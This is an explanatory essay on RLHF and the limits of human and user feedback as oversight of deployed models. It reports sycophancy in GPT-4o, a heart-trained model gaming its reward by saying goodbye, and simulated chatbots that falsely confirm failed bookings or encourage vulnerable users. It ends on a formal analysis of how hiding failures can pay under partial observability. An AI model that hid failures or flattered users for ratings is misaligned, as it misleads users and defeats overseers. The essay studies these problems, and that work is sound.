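# Human feedback as a check on AI behaviour when raters do not know the context of use

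## How human ratings train a language model, and what the rater is shown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. A language model trained only on large amounts of text will continue whatever text it receives, and has no particular tendency to answer a question well. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer that a computer could maximise, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, often when they could not have written either. RLHF turns many such choices into a score and trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method became famous with ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, now treats it as one part of "post-training", the long sequence of steps that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

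Suppose a parent tells a language model that their child has had a fever since yesterday and asks what to do. The model produces two answers. One advises keeping the child at home with fluids and paracetamol, and seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. The other advises going to a clinic today, and adds that one nearby is open until six. A rater then has to pick the better answer. Raters, also called "annotators" or "labellers" in papers, are people who judge outputs for training or evaluation.

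### From choices to a reward

The standard method comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Before collecting ratings, they had about 40 contractors write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Ouyang and colleagues generated four to nine answers per prompt and had a rater rank them. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Each comparison is a preference judgement, a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt.

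The next step replaces the rater with a prediction. A reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the stay-at-home answer 2.3 and the clinic answer 1.3, the gap is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that a rater will choose the stay-at-home answer 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

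Training checks these predictions against the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the stay-at-home answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the clinic answer. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 2.3 has no meaning on its own. It indicates only how an answer compares with another, not whether the answer is good. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data* that the rater's choice is used in training even when every answer offered is wrong.

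In the last step the language model answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, a language model pushed hard against it can end up with answers that score well for bad reasons. The quantity to maximise therefore includes a charge for drifting away from the starting point:

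reward − β × log(p_new / p_start)

The two probabilities are those that the model in training and the model before this step assign to the same answer. The coefficient β sets how heavily the model is penalised for drifting from the earlier version, and was 0.02 for InstructGPT. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

The training method worked very well when judged by more ratings of the kind used in training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and raters who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate.

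Direct preference optimisation uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model, training the language model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In AI feedback, a language model acting as an AI judge replaces the human rater, often following written principles, while the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

### What the rater has to go on

Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of their labelling tool. They show the prompt on the left and one answer at a time beside it, with a scale from 1 to 7 for overall quality and a column of yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer gives harmful advice. The rater then ranks all the answers, with ties allowed. Lambert describes two other scales, a five-point one with a tie in the middle and an eight-point one, from Anthropic's early work, that doesn't allow ties. Training usually keeps only which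 answer the rater preferred, so a judgement that one answer is slightly better, depending on where the user lives, is recorded the same way as a judgement that it is far better.

Raters follow written guidelines on how to weigh one quality of an answer against another. InstructGPT's raters were asked to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were very unclear. Helpfulness came first when they labelled training data, but in the final evaluations truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority, most strictly in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. The rule of thumb for borderline cases was to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A rater who applies this rule to the fever question considers their own child, clinic and bank balance instead of the parent's.

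Time is also short. Lambert describes vendors delivering judgements in weekly batches, with a typical contract lasting perhaps six weeks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements, and that rating tasks require an answer from people who might not otherwise have offered one.

The InstructGPT team acknowledged that their raters were not the users who had written the prompts and could not see where an answer would be used. Early in the project, the team asked raters to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They asked about narrower things instead, such as violent content.

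In early RLHF work, raters could see most of what they needed to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over each choice. About an hour of such feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a rater can mostly judge from the clip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) focused on summaries, which a rater can still check against the original. InstructGPT was then trained to answer nearly anything that OpenAI's customers typed in, and raters could no longer see much of what made an answer good.

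### Deployment context

The missing information is called deployment context. It consists of the facts about a model's actions, its user, the consequences and the setting that determine whether an output was good. Each of these can change which fever answer is better.

The clinic answer includes an opening time. An assistant with web access may have looked that up, or it may have tried, received an error and filled in a likely hour. The sentence reads the same either way, so a rater without a log of the model's actions has to guess which happened.

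The rater also doesn't know the child's age, because the parent never mentioned it. A day at home is usually reasonable for a feverish six-year-old who is drinking and playing, but a six-week-old with a fever needs to see a doctor the same day, and advice to stay home could do serious harm. The best reply may well be to ask the child's age, but a rater can only rank the answers that the model produced.

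What happened after the conversation also matters, but a transcript rarely includes it. The fever may have gone by morning. Or the parent may have measured a dose meant for one strength of syrup from a bottle of another, in which case a small ambiguity in the wording was the most important thing about the answer.

Finally, context includes the user's location, with its norms, language, law and services. Where malaria is common, a feverish child needs a test promptly, so advice to wait until the third day, which would be unremarkable in Oslo, is dangerous. Where the nearest clinic is a day's travel away, "go today" is of little use without advice on what to do in the meantime. Local law determines which medicines a pharmacist may sell without a prescription. A brand name may be unfamiliar in another country. In some families, the person typing is not the one who decides whether to see a doctor.

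Context-aware rating means judging an output with information about the person who will act on it, and context-blind rating means judging it without that information. Many judgements don't need it. A rater can see on the page whether an answer keeps to two paragraphs or whether a summary contradicts its source, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters' choices are probably sound where one answer is clearly better than the other. But the fever question looks just as easy to judge, and nothing on the screen shows the rater that the deciding fact is missing.

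### Measuring whether raters agree

Developers seldom have a correct answer to check ratings against, so they compare the raters with each other. They measure inter-rater reliability, which is how much more often different raters give the same item the same judgement than they would by chance.

How good an agreement rate is depends heavily on the rate expected by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters choosing between two summaries agreed 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In one task in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a rater and a researcher choosing the best of four summaries agreed only 38% of the time, but chance would give 25%.

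Krippendorff's alpha puts such figures on one scale:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Chance here means the result of shuffling all the ratings at random across the items. A rough calculation gives an alpha of 1 − 0.28 / 0.50, or 0.44, for the pairs of summaries and 1 − 0.62 / 0.75, or 0.17, for the four-way choice. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and zero means that the raters agree no more than shuffled ratings would. A negative value means that they agree less than that, as when two people consistently choose opposite answers. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. That standard was developed around coding tasks with explicit rules, so it is not very surprising that preference data falls short of it, but 0.44 does mean that one rater's choice is an unreliable guide to another's.

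Scores on a numerical scale require a different statistic, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from the raters and from noise. At 0.9, differences between the answers account for 90% of the variation. At 0, knowing which answer someone scored doesn't help predict the score. An estimate from data can fall below zero, although the true share cannot, when scores for the same answer differ more than scores for different answers do.

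The fever question shows how that might happen. One rater imagines a family next door to a hospital, and scores the stay-at-home answer 2 and the clinic answer 6. Another imagines a family a day's travel from any doctor, and scores them 6 and 2. Both answers average 4, and the intraclass correlation is −1, the lowest value possible with two raters. In a real dataset, a slightly negative value is usually noise around zero, but a strongly negative one suggests that raters are working from opposite assumptions or that someone has misread the scale as reversed. It also matters whether a reported figure describes one rater or the average of several, since a correlation of 0.30 for single raters becomes 0.68 for the average of five.

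None of these statistics can show that the raters are right. If every rater lives near a free clinic, they may all prefer "go today" and so agree very closely, even if the parent who asked has no clinic to go to. Repeating the question to the same rater does not reveal this kind of error either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". That person will give perfectly consistent answers over time while judging something other than what the developer meant to ask about.

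### Human preference data in 2026

Training recipes have changed considerably since InstructGPT. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes open recipes in 2024 that combined direct preference optimisation with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This kind of reinforcement learning became the main part of training in 2025, and several developers now train many specialist models and merge them into one. Human preferences are still used, mostly for things a program cannot check, including tone and much advice.

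Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Leading developers still pay for human judgements and treat the resulting data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model. Developers also collect user signals, which are reactions people give inside the product, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side. Some developers train on these signals, and others use them only to compare models.

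Outsiders can inspect very little of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer series comes closest, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the series' guidelines, rater training and manual reviews. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that companies normally keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Without both the instructions and the raters' judgements, outsiders cannot check whether a finished model behaves in the way raters were told to prefer.

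A recent exception is OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 contested prompts. Participants also rated, from −10 to 10, criteria that a good answer should meet or avoid, and could add their own. The published dataset therefore includes people's reasons as well as their choices, which almost no other dataset does. The prompts were synthetic and written for a hypothetical user, so there was no real person whose circumstances a participant could have known.

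## What continuing feedback needs in order to check a deployed model

Developers use human judgements for training, measurement and oversight. Suppose the parent with the feverish child gives the stay-at-home answer a thumbs-up. If the developer trains a reward model on that thumbs-up, so that later versions give more answers like it, it is a training signal. It is a measurement if the developer counts thumbs-ups to find out whether users like the new version better than the old one. Feedback counts as oversight only if somebody detects that the model is behaving badly and the developer fixes it as a result.

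Training on ratings can improve a model's average answer while leaving a rare and dangerous one unchanged. An accurate measurement changes nothing if nobody acts on it. Measuring a model with the same signal that trained it is particularly risky, because training has already pushed the model towards whatever scores well on that signal.

Continuing feedback means human judgements that a developer collects repeatedly after release and uses to correct later versions. It works as oversight only if mistakes get fixed, and that depends on five conditions.

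### The five conditions

Suppose a model has started telling parents everywhere to wait until the third day of a fever before seeking care, including parents in places where malaria is common. What would it take for ratings to stop this?

Coverage requires the rated cases to resemble real use. If one conversation in 10,000 is a fever question from a malarial region, raters who see 2,000 randomly chosen conversations a week will come across such a question about once every five weeks.

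Raters also need visibility, which means they can see the facts that matter, in this case where the parent lives. They need competence too, which is the ability to judge what they see. A rater who reads that the family is in Kisumu, in western Kenya, still has to know that malaria is common there.

Aggregation, the rule that turns several judgements into one label or reward, must preserve warnings from individual raters. If only one rater in five knows that malaria makes an answer dangerous, and the majority decides the label, the dataset will record that answer as the better one. Combining judgements cancels out only the mistakes that differ from person to person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may lean in the same direction, in which case checks on agreement will not remove the error.

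Finally, the result must lead to a timely correction of the model. A warning added to the training data for a version due in two months does not help a child who is ill this week.

Feedback leads to a fix only when all five conditions hold. If each held for 80% of bad answers, independently of the others, feedback would lead to a fix for 0.8⁵ of them, or about a third. Real failures are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly the losses add up.

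A developer doesn't need to catch every bad answer. A model that makes a mistake once will usually make it thousands of times, and catching it once may be enough. This is probably the best argument for continuing feedback, and it holds when the problem is thin coverage or careless slips, which more ratings will eventually make up for. It doesn't hold when the problem is a fact that no rater can see or that none of them knows. If raters can't see where the parent lives, for example, a million ratings are no better on that point than a hundred.

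### Fifteen versions of Meta's character models

One of the most detailed public accounts of continuing feedback comes from Meta, whose users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters, dated from March 2024 to March 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, after which Meta released a new version roughly every three to six weeks. Each time, it sampled recent conversations, had raters judge them, updated its reward models, trained a new version and tested it on users, whose conversations were then used in the next round.

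Raters saw the character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far, and the latest reply or replies. Some worked from logged conversations, and others chatted with the character and judged each reply as it came. They chose the more engaging of two replies, answered questions such as whether the character had refused a harmless request, and rewrote poor replies. In a separate task, they gently provoked the character to see whether it would stick to its instructions.

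Raters could see what they needed for that last task. If a user has created a grumpy pirate, the instructions and the conversation are enough for a rater to tell whether the character is still a grumpy pirate. But raters could see nothing about the user beyond what the user had typed.

To broaden coverage, Meta removed near-duplicate conversations, required at least 10% of the sample to be opening messages, capped each character at 3%, and balanced regions and languages. A privacy and safety filter was applied before these steps, so these raters presumably never saw the worst conversations. Automatic classifiers and separate human reviewers handled safety.

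Ratings also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted raters' choices 73% of the time on September's logged conversations, but only 57% of the time on October's. On conversations that raters had held themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Adding the new data brought accuracy back up. In another test, Meta trained the same model on either prompts from its latest version's traffic or prompts from earlier versions, and the recent prompts led to clearly more engagement. So a developer who collects ratings once and uses the reward model for a year has a coverage problem, even if the original sample was excellent.

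In the best-known result, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 (March 2024) to 5.8% in version 8 (August 2024). The rate was already down to 7.5% in version 7, the last before launch, so most of the fall came from the feedback of internal testers and paid raters rather than the public. An AI judge scored conversations in which staff and experts mildly challenged the characters. On a broader set of prompts, the rate fell less, from about 27% to 16%.

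Meta's work on reply language is a better example of oversight after release. Meta found that the characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, and that the reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. It collected the failures from live traffic, added preference judgements to correct the reward model, and retrained. On a deliberately hard test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. All five conditions held because the failure was common, visible in the text and obvious to anyone who reads Hindi, and Meta turned the complaints into new training data.

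Fixing the reward is not always enough to fix the behaviour. Meta tried to reduce emojis by stripping them from replies before the reward model scored the text, so that emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues also ran an experiment in which three raters judged each pair of replies. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen rating per pair did about as well as those trained only on pairs where all three raters agreed. Single ratings were much less useful for testing. Training raised a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point when the test used single ratings, and by about four when it used unanimous ones. Noisy ratings average out over a large training set, but in a test they can obscure real progress,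 and presumably real deterioration too.

### What went wrong with version 12

Meta tested each new version in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new version or the current one. Each test lasted seven days and typically gave 10% of traffic to each group. Meta compared the groups on engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the week in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

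Before that, Meta calculated a win rate, which is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. It did this separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers. The results for the versions after launch were as follows.

| Version | Date | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
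|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

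Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts of any version, but it was the only one that made users less active. On internal prompts, the reward model scored the previous version higher. Nie and colleagues attribute this to training that pushed the model too hard towards replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores were no longer reliable. The 70.7% win rate reflected the signal used in training, so it was not an independent measurement. The A/B test revealed the problem because users' behaviour in that week had played no part in training version 12. The next version followed about six weeks later.

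Meta then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and did very well. The ceiling would therefore have flagged two of Meta's best versions along with its worst, version 12. Version 12 had a 27-point gap between its two win rates, while the next largest gap was 11 points. Nie and colleagues also recommend watching for such gaps, which looks more useful than the ceiling, although one failure is little evidence for any rule.

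A more serious limitation of Meta's A/B test is that it measured only engagement. It was good at detecting when a model became less engaging, as version 12 did, but it would not have detected a model that was engaging and bad for people. Breadth and depth go up when people come back more often and do more, even if someone is losing sleep over a character they can't stop talking to. Nie and colleagues name well-being among the purposes of the product, but none of the metrics they report measures it.

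### Hearts and thumbs as rewards

User signals seem an obvious replacement for hired raters, because users know their own circumstances and constantly react to answers without being paid. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several of these signals, including whether a user would tap thumbs-up and whether they would reply within ten minutes. They decided not to use the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate replies. The best replies became examples for the next version to imitate.

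Users' reactions are biased in several ways. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give their thumbs-up to the answer that follows it, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour a long answer over a question. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when the character the model is playing is thanking them and wishing them good night, and this rewards flattery. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs a lot between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a predictor can score well by recognising the type without assessing the reply. It can also detect whether the user sounded happy earlier in the conversation and wrongly credit the latest reply.

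Another team at Meta used feedback from users of the Meta AI chatbot directly in training (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, but only about one answer in a thousand receives one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

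In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. The 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both.

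The model also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart, because users tend to give hearts when they are leaving. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and then 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and it did so again each time they typed more.

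The reward model was excellent at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style, and recommended using it alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. That seems right, and it means that a model can predict very accurately what users will like and still be close to useless for finding out whether they have been misinformed.

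Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Many of the missing questions were probably pleasantries such as "How can I help you further?", but Meta's character team found the same pressure against clarifying questions, and in the fever conversation the best reply is to ask how old the child is. Training on user signals makes the model less likely to ask for the information that raters lack.

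### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar experience when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic: it pleased people at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

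At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. The model update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

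A small extra reward for agreeing with the user can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In a simple case of sycophancy, half of a model's answers agree with the user, half challenge them, and agreeing adds 0.1 to the reward. Under the training objective in the previous section, the best-scoring model's odds of agreeing are e^(0.1/β) times the starting odds, where β is the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. That model agrees 73% of the time when β is 0.1, and 99% of the time when β is 0.02, the value for InstructGPT. Training may not reach this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a general theory of how a bias in comparison data passes into the reward and then into the model, and describes earlier evidence as mostly observational. OpenAI's explanation has the same weakness, because several things changed at once.

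Most signals before launch favoured the update. Scores on OpenAI's fixed test sets generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk, but no test before launch measured sycophancy.

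The other evidence came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the metrics over their unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Some testers had noticed a problem, so visibility and competence had not failed altogether. The warning was lost in aggregation, when OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against metrics that didn't measure what the testers had noticed.

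The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that is more critical of OpenAI. It reports that the update won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, people who had talked to the model at length had doubts, and management released it because it was popular with users.

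OpenAI corrected the model quickly, however. By Sunday 27 April it could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Feedback therefore did work as oversight here, though only after the update had reached the public. It helped that OpenAI could return to an earlier version instead of training a new one.

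OpenAI promised to let problems such as sycophancy and deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add an optional trial phase for interested users. It also began measuring sycophancy before release. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

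Those are large improvements. Since OpenAI was now training against a sycophancy score, the fall on the fixed prompts is weaker evidence, for the same reason that version 12's win rate was misleading. The figures from real traffic are more convincing, provided that the scoring can recognise forms of sycophancy that the training did not target. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included a test set for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which the launch process in April had also left out. More than 170 mental health experts worked with OpenAI on that update and provided expertise that neither users nor ordinary raters could.

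### What users know and what they don't

Developers should still listen to users, who know what they meant by a question, whether the instructions worked on their computer, and how far away the clinic is. A thumbs-up or a heart records little of this, but written complaints can include it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much users' comments help a model fix its answers. They took 1,000 complaints and corrections from real chatbot conversations and had a large and a small language model revise the original answers with and without the user's comment. The comment raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's problem from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. However, the exact percentages are doubtful, because an AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the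 problem, and it agreed only weakly with a human checker on this data (a kappa of 0.24, read like Krippendorff's alpha). The researchers ran the same comparison on answers in which they had planted errors, where agreement with the human checker was 0.81. There, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 43% to 78%.

An AI judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the user's comment. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge could also declare a tie, so 50% isn't quite the right benchmark, but these are poor results for cases with a clear winner. Evidently, missing context is a problem for AI judges as well as for human raters. A developer who relies on such a judge could try user feedback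 and then drop it because the judge failed to detect its benefit.

An AI classifier labelled about 48% of the comments as applying to anyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reasonably left out the personal comments, since a model should not learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. But these comments are useful for oversight because each one marks a question where the right answer depended on something the model hadn't been told. A developer could use them to work out when the model should ask for more information.

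Users also fail to notice some harms when they rate a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. An AI classifier flagged those in which Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, or taking over their moral judgements or personal decisions. The flagged conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's guidance, for example by sending a message it wrote for them, and these conversations often showed regret. People seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, and someone who has taken on a false belief has no reason to complain about it. The sample only includes people who chose to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues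 could not tell how the same people would have rated a different answer.

An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on feedback from users played by language models. Some of these users gave good ratings when the model, acting as a therapy chatbot, encouraged them to do something destructive, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rated it this way, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't establish how often this would happen with real people, but it shows that a model can get good ratings from 98% of users while seriously harming the rest.

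In another of their simulations, a user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot would tell users that the booking had gone through, or try to talk them out of the trip. A user given a false confirmation would discover the problem at the airport, long after giving the rating. A hired rater who reads only the conversation would see the same confirmation and never learn that it was false.

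## When raters cannot see what the model did

Raters work under partial observability when they see only part of what happened and fill in the rest with their beliefs, as when a rater trusts a false booking confirmation. The problem is as old as RLHF. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be holding it, and the raters approved.

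Raters miss far more when a language model works as an agent, running commands, browsing websites and editing files before it reports back. They may see only the report, or the report and a log too long to read.

### What RLHF rewards when raters see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens in this situation. An agent does its work, which produces a full history s of everything that happened. The rater sees only an observation of that history, O(s), such as a log file. Several histories can leave the same log, so the rater has to form a belief about which of them occurred, and rates the log by the average value of those histories, weighted by that belief:

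G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

G(s′) is the true value of a possible history s′, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater assigns to s′ after seeing the log. The rater chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the reward. A reward model trained on enough of these choices will therefore learn G_obs, although the developer wanted it to learn G.

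The agent's way of behaving is called a policy, π. Each policy has a true value and an apparent one:

J(π) = average of G(s) over the histories that π produces

J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) over the same histories

The developer wants a high J, but RLHF maximises J_obs, which is how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater.

The rater can overestimate a single history by E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) or underestimate it by E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors under a policy, Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy.

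Deceptive inflation means that the rater overestimates the policy more than the reference policy, and that it looks better as a result:

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

Overjustification means that the rater underestimates the policy less, but that it is actually worse:

Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who uses a whole weekly meeting to prove that last week's work got done. The supervisor ends up better informed, but this is a poor use of the meeting because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

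The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same history always produces the same log. Suppose π_true is truly the best policy but does not look best to raters, while π_obs looks best to them but is not truly the best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π_true.

The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, or J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. Since π_obs looks better than π_true but is worse, its gap must be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation in a policy that looks better, and overjustification is less underestimation in a policy that is worse.

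The theorem doesn't require the agent to intend anything. It also doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be trivial, or zero if the best-looking policy is also the best one. Lang and colleagues argue that the same result holds for direct preference optimisation, since it learns from the same choices.

### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose an agent tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. (This example and its numbers are invented, not taken from Lang and colleagues.) A success is worth 4 and always appears in the log. A failure shown to the user is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −4, because the user then relies on a program that isn't there. When the log contains no report, the rater assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1 − q to the agent never having tried, which is worth 0.

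| What the agent does | True value | Value according to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows failures | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides failures | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4) = 0 | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4q) = 2 − 2q |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −4q |

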